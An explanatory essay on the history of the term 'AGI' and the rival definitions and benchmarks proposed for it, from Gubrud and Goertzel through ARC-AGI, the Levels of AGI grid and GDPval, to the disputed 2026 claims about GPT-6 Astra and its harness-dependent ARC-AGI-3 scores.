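# Why "AGI" has no agreed definition, and how the undefined term unites people inside AI companies

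## Where did the term "AGI" come from, and what was it for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. Several of the largest AI companies name it as their goal, and *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that the pursuit has directed trillions of dollars of investment. But in September 2026, a reporter asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally claiming to have achieved AGI. He answered that the word was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Huxiu.

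The history of the term "AGI" partly explains its vagueness. The people who popularized it wanted a name for research that many of their colleagues thought disreputable. They hoped the name would help them find collaborators and money, and they didn't need a test of success for that.

### An old ambition and a military forecast

The ambition to build a machine with general intelligence is as old as the field of AI. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", proposed in 1955 to work from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Three years later, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would, within "a visible future", handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, dates the retreat from this ambition to the end of the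 1960s, when most researchers turned to specific problems, and then to those with economic value, such as finding cancer in radiological images. Chess is an example of the shift to specific problems. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence, but the programs that eventually won did so by searching a tree of moves and countermoves, a method that gave them no wider competence.

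Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He warned of an arms race in "assemblers", machines that would build weapons, and copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. He saw AI as a second route to the same danger. He argued that people limit how fast a country can arm because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. That limit would disappear if computers replaced human brains throughout the military and the factories that supply it.

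His definition follows from this worry. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in speed and complexity, that can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. The systems did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious, as long as they could take over jobs such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle.

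Gubrud proposed no test for deciding when a system had reached this point. His warning did not need one, because it was about the direction of development. He doubted that there would be a recognisable moment when machines equalled people, and expected AI systems to evolve "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

### A title for a book

The phrase caught on only after other people invented it again. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with his colleague Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build machines with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since a chess program is also real AI in its own way, and he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) Goertzel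 recalls that he did not love the phrase but soon found it better than the alternatives. None of them seems to have known of Gubrud's paper. Around 2005, by Huxiu's account, Gubrud pointed out in one of the community's online discussions that he had used the words eight years earlier.

Goertzel did the most to spread the new term, but he never claimed that it had a precise meaning. He liked it because it kept the familiar "AI" and echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests aim to measure. But he thought "artificial" suggested a mere tool, and "general" was too strong because every real system handles some kinds of problem better than others. He also wrote that outside highly abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means, and he cited a paper in which Legg and a co-author had gathered more than 70 definitions.

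In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had lacked a name and that "in this book we christen it". They distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". That description identifies researchers by their goal, without setting a level of performance that a machine would have to reach. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the same distinction by contrasting the contributors' work with programs confined to a single specialty: chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving.

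Goertzel was equally open about his practical motives when Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him for *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He said a main goal was to make it easier to attract money or volunteer collaborators for his own projects, although he also hoped to encourage such research more widely. In 2005 he asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, to help him raise funds. After struggling with investors, Klein decided that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. They organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and Klein paid for most of it himself so that researchers could attend free. About 40 came, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview of the field. Goertzel says he realised there that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of harming their reputations.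 A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event.

The organisers deliberately left the method open. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier writers on human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favoured approach, and he wanted a community that was neutral between approaches. The early participants included Marcus Hutter, whose work drew on Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theories, Paul Rosenbloom, who came from a long-running cognitive architecture project called SOAR, and Selmer Bringsjord, who built on formal logic in McCarthy's tradition. They disagreed about what intelligence consists of, but a loose definition of AGI let them all submit papers to the same conference. A strict definition would probably have favoured some of them over others.

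The early AGI community was interested in definitions. The proceedings of the 2006 workshop, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in artificial general intelligence* (2007), include a chapter that collects definitions of intelligence, and Goertzel later published a formal account of how the generality of a system's intelligence differs from its degree. But people could belong to the community without accepting any of these proposals. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel wrote that AGI refers, "roughly speaking", to a type of research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. AGI in this sense was an activity, and the idea of AGI as an event with an arrival date became prominent later.

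### Neighbouring terms

Writers often confuse AGI with four other terms that appear alongside it. Narrow AI, the simplest of these, covers systems that work in a single specialised area. In a 2007 talk, Goertzel said he believed he had picked up the expression from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

Kurzweil called the opposite of narrow AI "strong AI", by which he meant roughly what Goertzel means by AGI. But philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim, which John Searle had formulated and rejected, that a computer running the right program would really have a mind. AGI concerns abilities rather than minds, so a person could believe in AGI without accepting that claim, or accept the claim without believing in AGI. Goertzel also objected that "strong AI" implies "weak AI" as its opposite. He thought this needlessly insulting to the builders of a system like IBM's Deep Blue,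 which was very strong at chess.

Researchers used the phrase "human-level AI" well before 2002, and many now treat it as a synonym for AGI. But "human-level" emphasizes how well a system performs compared with people, while "general" emphasizes the range of tasks it can do. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", because nothing suggests that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence.

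Superintelligence lies beyond that point and means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly everything, though it has no agreed test either. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human in every intellectual activity.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses two examples to distinguish how broad a system's abilities are from how strong they are. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, were barely articulate but general, since people could ask them to do almost anything. He concludes that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, and he and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. Someone who expects AGI to match skilled people in every field will find that absurd.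 Agüera y Arcas also complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, uses the phrase "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" and equates AGI with strong AI in the next sentence.

### From research banner to company mission

Legg took the ambition into industry when he co-founded DeepMind, which Google now owns, with Demis Hassabis. But the definition that people quote most often comes from the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, when it described itself as a non-profit research company. The Charter is a short statement of the principles OpenAI meant to follow in pursuing its mission. That mission was to ensure that AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity.

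OpenAI's definition is closer to Gubrud's than to Goertzel's, whether or not anyone there had read Gubrud, because it too identifies AGI by the human labour it could replace. The Charter names AGI twelve times, and refers to the "timeline to AGI", to what will happen "before AGI", and to the possibility that another project might build it first. The term had brought researchers together around a common interest, but now it referred to a future achievement, and a company had made promises about how it would behave as that achievement approached.

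The wording varied even in that first month. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), a news report from 10 April, quoted the definition and then restated it as a wish to make machines smarter than people. Eight days later, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told the US House of Representatives that the company's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity (Clark, 2018), which is the mission sentence with a different term for AGI. OpenAI has also used the definition "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This is looser than the Charter's definition, since a system that reasons better than most people but lacks the autonomy to hold down a job might satisfy it and still fail the Charter's.

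In *Our principles* (2026), Altman repeats that OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he uses the term only twice and does not define it. The news site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), read the document as shifting attention from the future towards the present.

### Operational definitions and thresholds

The Charter's wording is more specific than anything in the preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's book, but it still lacks an operational definition, one that specifies a measurement and a pass mark so that two observers would reach the same conclusion. For example, two careful, honest witnesses can watch the same driver leave a bar and disagree about whether he is drunk. Traffic law avoids this disagreement by setting a measurable limit, which in most American states is 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Any two competent laboratories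 should agree on whether a sample exceeds it.

A threshold is the point on a scale at which something starts to count, in this case as over the limit. Blood alcohol can be measured chemically, but legislators have to choose the threshold, and they choose differently. Utah sets its limit at 0.05, so a driver at 0.06 is over the limit there and under it in neighbouring Nevada. A precise threshold also may not match what people ordinarily mean by "drunk". Some people drive badly at 0.04, and some habitual drinkers seem steady at 0.09. A fixed legal limit lets people agree on the verdict, though in some cases the verdict looks wrong.

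OpenAI's definition is closer to "drunk" than to a blood alcohol limit of 0.08. It refers to something that might be measured, economically valuable work, but OpenAI didn't specify how to measure it, and "most" isn't a threshold until somebody decides what to count. AGI is also harder to test for than drunkenness because there is no single substance to look for. Roitblat argues that researchers have no quantitative way to estimate how close they are to general intelligence, and that passing a test doesn't settle the matter, since a system might have used a method that works only on that test.

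This matters little at a conference, where people can share a loose word and go on disagreeing, but it matters more when they mistake the shared word for a shared goal. In their position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this the "illusion of consensus" and warn that vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute. They do not hold that disputed concepts are bad in themselves, and they decline to define AGI because the dispute is part of their subject.

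OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The trigger specifies the odds and the period, but includes no test for whether a project has built AGI.

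## What definitions have been proposed, and how would each be measured?

Researchers have proposed several tests that could fill the gap in OpenAI's Charter, but they disagree about what to measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI into families by what each counts as the unit of achievement. Two definitions that both use the phrase "human-level" belong to different families if one counts finished tasks and the other measures how little practice the system needed to finish them. Sorted this way, the main proposals fall into six families.

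### Reaching goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, worked with Marcus Hutter on the most abstract of the definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced a large collection of expert opinions to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

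Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, receives those actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Σ means adding up the products for every such environment that a computer could simulate. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

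The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit of description. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next, but examiners would mark that wrong because the rule is needlessly complicated.

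A simplified example with two environments shows how the formula works. One is a game, described by Legg and Hutter, that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The other is chess. If the alternation game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10 (realistic figures would be much larger), their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A simple learning program might collect 0.9 in the alternation game and 0.1 at chess, for a score of 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.113. A chess program that can do nothing else collects 0 in the alternation game and 1 at chess, so it scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

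Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as only asymptotically computable, so estimates can approach the true value without the tester ever knowing how close they are. A practical test would therefore sample environments at random and weight the agent's results by program length.

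Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence has none. If randomness meant passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

The formula has another problem that is harder to answer. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose the toy case used a machine with the rules of chess built in, so that chess took 2 bits to describe and the alternation game took 5. The ranking would reverse without any change to either agent, because the learning program would now score 0.9/32 + 0.1/4, or about 0.053, and the chess program would score 0.25.

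Legg and Hutter knew about this. They point out that changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed amount, and they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. But they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, is harsher, arguing that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights themselves. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way.

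The formula has no pass mark. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, but AIXI is impossible to compute. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score well, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human sense organs. They thought that some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

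### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, then at Google, thought an absolute scale of this kind was a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that people are general only within a limited range. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He concluded that a useful test has to be about the kinds of task people can do.

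He also distinguished intelligence from skill. A developer can "buy" skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, and the resulting program may be helpless at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", the rate at which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. With his notation slightly simplified, the formula is:

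Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the testers place on a solution. C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is the probability that the system receives it. P stands for priors, the share of the solution the system contained before training. E stands for experience, the relevant new information it received during training. GD is generalisation difficulty, which measures, from 0 to 1, how far the final situations differ from the practice ones. If the simplest program that handles the practice situations also handles the final ones, GD is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score.

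Suppose two systems learn to solve a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs experience of 0.2 and the slow one needs 1.4. The last part of the formula gives 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1 for the quick learner and 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.4) = 0.25 for the slow one. They end up equally skilled, but Chollet would call the quick learner four times as intelligent on this task.

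P, E and GD all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's K, they cannot be computed exactly. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of 1,000 visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. In one puzzle, the rule is to pick out the shape that appears most often, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line that rebounds off a red obstacle. The test-taker then receives a new input grid and has to construct the output, including its height and width. The original format allowed three attempts per grid and gave no credit for nearly right answers. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

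Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. He also tried to make the puzzles require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with: notions of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. No puzzle involves language. He reported that a typical person could solve most of them without practice, and that three people with high IQs had, between them, solved every puzzle.

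The main difficulty is that an ARC score records how many puzzles a system solved but leaves out much of the formula, including the priors and experience it used to solve them. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on a vast number of similar puzzles, without making it a more efficient learner. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. That comparison concerns costs, which Chollet treats separately from how much information a learner needs, but it confirms that accuracy alone is a poor guide to efficiency. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI reasoning models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 and examines whether they acquire each rule as a skill they can reuse in closely related problems.

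Chollet anticipated several of these problems. He wrote that he had not measured the generalisation difficulty of the puzzles or established that success at them predicted success at anything else. He also wrote that developers might find unintelligent shortcuts. He and his collaborators have responded with harder versions. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private puzzles, according to Aguilera Briones. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments, similar to a format Chollet recommended in 2019.

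None of these tests has an official score for AGI. Chollet considers general intelligence a matter of degree, and he calls an AI "general" if its generality is comparable to that of people. He suggested that a system that solves ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this claim highly speculative.

### Performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced a single threshold with a grid that has performance on one axis and separates narrow systems from general ones on the other. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms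 everyone.

To place a system on the grid, testers would give it a broad set of mental tasks and compare its results with those of adults with the relevant skills. A program that translated better than 60 percent of skilled translators would be Competent at translation. To be a Competent AGI, it would have to reach that standard on most of the tasks. Aguilera Briones says Competent AGI matches most earlier conceptions of AGI, and reports that no public system had reached that level.

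Accounts differ on where the grid places the chatbots of the time. Aguilera Briones puts frontier language models at "Emerging AGI", the first level, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) classes current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI. Both can be accurate, because a chatbot might match a skilled adult at writing short essays and still do much worse across the full range of tasks. But a journalist asking whether such a chatbot was AGI could get either answer from the grid.

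The percentiles depend on choices the grid leaves open. Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. A translation program could be at the 95th percentile of bilingual adults and the 40th percentile of professional translators. The choice of tasks matters even more for breadth, because a tester could make a system look more or less general by adding tasks it does well or badly.

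Morris and her colleagues did not supply a fixed set of tasks. They argued that nobody can list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, and that a suitable benchmark would have to be "living", with new tasks added over time. This keeps the benchmark current, but a system could then lose its place on the grid because the tasks had changed. People can still use the grid to describe progress without agreeing on a single moment when AGI arrives.

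### Matching a person's mental profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of the proposals to an operational definition. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include prominent AI researchers who disagree about much else. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by analysing the results of many mental tests and grouping together the tests on which the same people tended to do well.

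Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten areas and give each a weight of 10 percent. They then split the areas into narrower abilities with points of their own. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, each worth 2 percent. The pass mark is 100 percent. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Area (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
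|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
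| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The results are jagged, with abilities at or above human level in some areas and far below it in others. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers' workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", can hide such gaps from users. For example, a model that cannot retain what it learned yesterday may still be able to reread a very long transcript of yesterday's conversation. The researchers argue that this workaround is expensive and fails for work that requires weeks of accumulated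 context.

The total depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 51. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and that a total can mislead, since a system could score 90 percent and still be severely limited because it cannot form memories at all. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten areas along with the total.

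Legg and Hutter had already objected to this general approach in 2007. When psychologists test a person, they can assume that the person is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for answering common test questions. A computer might be, and could then earn a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless outside the test. The grouping of abilities raises a similar doubt, because it comes from patterns in human scores, and a machine's abilities may not correlate in the same way.

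Hendrycks and colleagues try to meet this objection by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed list of questions. Evaluators can rephrase the questions, or replace them with better ones, to catch a model that has trained on the test. But this flexibility makes the measurement less exact. People grade the systems by hand, and the paper acknowledges that they could arrive at different scores. Its AGI score is much more precise than the Charter's wording, but less reproducible than a laboratory blood test should be.

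The pass mark is also stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every area. Many people with university degrees would fall short. The test leaves out physical abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict how much work a system could automate.

### Doing economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is attractive because it refers directly to something people care about, whether machines can do their jobs. It does not depend on how a mind is organised. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson made a similar proposal in 2005, writing that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. But anyone testing the Charter's definition would have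 to decide what nearly every word in it means.

"Most" requires a way of counting. Imagine an economy with 100 workers, of whom 60 do care and warehouse work for $30,000 a year and 40 do office work for $90,000. A system that outperformed people at all of the office work and none of the rest would cover 40 percent of the jobs but two-thirds of the wages. It would be AGI if "most" meant most wages, but not if it meant most jobs. Counting tasks or hours worked could give other answers.

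"Economically valuable" might mean work that somebody pays for, which would include childminders but exclude parents who look after their own children. Technology also changes prices, which makes value harder to measure. If machines made translation almost free, translation might make up a much smaller share of the economy, and the machines would then seem to be doing less valuable work than before. A tester could avoid this by using the jobs and wages from a particular date, but the Charter does not specify a date.

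"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system that writes slightly worse reports than an analyst at a hundredth of the price outperforms her on cost but not on quality. The tester also has to decide whether to compare the system with an average worker or an expert, and whether that worker may use AI too. "Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much instruction and checking a system can need and still qualify. "Work" seems to include physical labour, although many people who use the definition have only office work in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

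In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the Charter's definition as impossible to assess, because testers would have to compare the system with people on an ever-growing set of tasks. A defender could reply that testers could sample the tasks, as statisticians routinely do with consumer prices.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, uses a sample of this kind. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first published results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert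 in just under half of comparisons.

GDPval is good evidence about the quality of a finished document, but it covers only part of the Charter's definition. OpenAI selected occupations that consist mainly of work on a computer, so the sample provides little evidence about the work of builders or care workers. In the original version, the model was given clear instructions, the necessary files and one attempt. Much of a lawyer's job happens before or after such an attempt, such as finding out what the client wants, noticing that a document is missing, or revising a draft after an argument with a colleague. A model could therefore match experts at every task in GDPval and still not be highly autonomous. The score is also a share of the comparisons in the sample, and nobody has specified what share would amount to "most economically valuable work".

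Measuring AGI by the money it earns is another way to avoid choosing tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, and they object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

### Adapting to new problems

Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, finds the comparison with human performance intuitive but hard to quantify. He prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, an idea he takes from Pei Wang, Goertzel's co-editor. On this view, an AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, and distinguish causes from effects. It would also have to balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already knew.

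Bennett objects that Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both treat intelligence as a property of software alone. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that runs it and f₃ is the environment, including the people who judge the result. Changing f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure even if f₁ stays the same. For example, a chess program that wins on a fast computer may run out of time on a slow one. Bennett therefore wants to assess the whole system in its environment, including how much energy and how many examples it needs.

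Under Bennett's rule, system A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task B can and some others. This avoids the arbitrary weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If one laboratory's system can design a vaccine but can't repair a telescope, and another's can do the reverse, neither is more adaptable. The same problem affects the pass mark, because human scientists differ in what they can do, and an artificial one would probably lack some ability that many of them have. Bennett's paper is a survey of the field and doesn't include experiments that would settle whether a particular system qualifies.

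Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also put adaptation first, but they reject human generality as the standard. They argue that people are specialists who don't notice their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, yet ordinary computers play far better than he does. By this reasoning, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

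Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any human task, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It would not need to have all these skills at once. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because they regard testing skills one by one as an endless job. They consider their definition closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general and do not want human performance as the main benchmark.

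Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly objected to the claim that people are not general, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They argued that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. They consider the human brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could accept the same facts about the brain, but they disagree about whether "general" should refer to what a learner could do with unlimited resources or with the resources it has.

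Speed of learning is easier to measure than the sum of all possible skills, but a tester still has to choose which skills the system should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks by requiring "utility", but they don't define it. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria and consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but that choice determines what a test would include. They also set no minimum speed, so a system that could surpass people at everything after a century of training would seem to meet the wording of their definition, although it would score badly on their measure.

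The table below compares the proposals. Only Hendrycks and colleagues give a single number at which AGI begins.

| Proposal | Unit of achievement | Test | Pass mark | Authors' affiliation at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Approximations only | None | IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and the Australian National University |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | ARC-AGI puzzles, as a partial substitute for the formula | No official score; generality comparable to people's | Google |
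| Morris and colleagues | Performance and breadth | Comparison with skilled adults; no fixed set of tasks | "Competent": the median skilled adult on most tasks | Google DeepMind |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Adapted human tests, graded by hand | 100% | Center for AI Safety, with many universities and companies |
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | None specified; GDPval samples part of it | "Most" such work | OpenAI |
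| Bennett | Range of tasks that a whole system can adapt to | None specified | Adapts as generally as a human scientist | Australian National University |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of learning useful tasks | Time to acquire new skills; no fixed set of tasks | Able to exceed people at any human task; no minimum speed | Columbia University, Distyl and New York University |

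## Why do the definitions disagree about the same system?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people who had seen the same test results immediately disagreed about whether it was AGI. Brockman said he personally thought it was. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objected that Huang had not defined the term. He also thought Astra did not meet the conventional definitions, despite its progress in areas such as programming, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), a Mexican news report.

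The AGI Society, which represents the research community Goertzel helped to found, tried to be more systematic in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Published on 10 September, the paper compares Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test. For the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

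### Two scores on one test

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. A system enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

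ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

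This memory mattered more than Astra's reasoning setting. With OpenAI's features and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent, far above its best result on the standard harness. With the same features and reasoning set to the maximum, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7 percent Astra scored using that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

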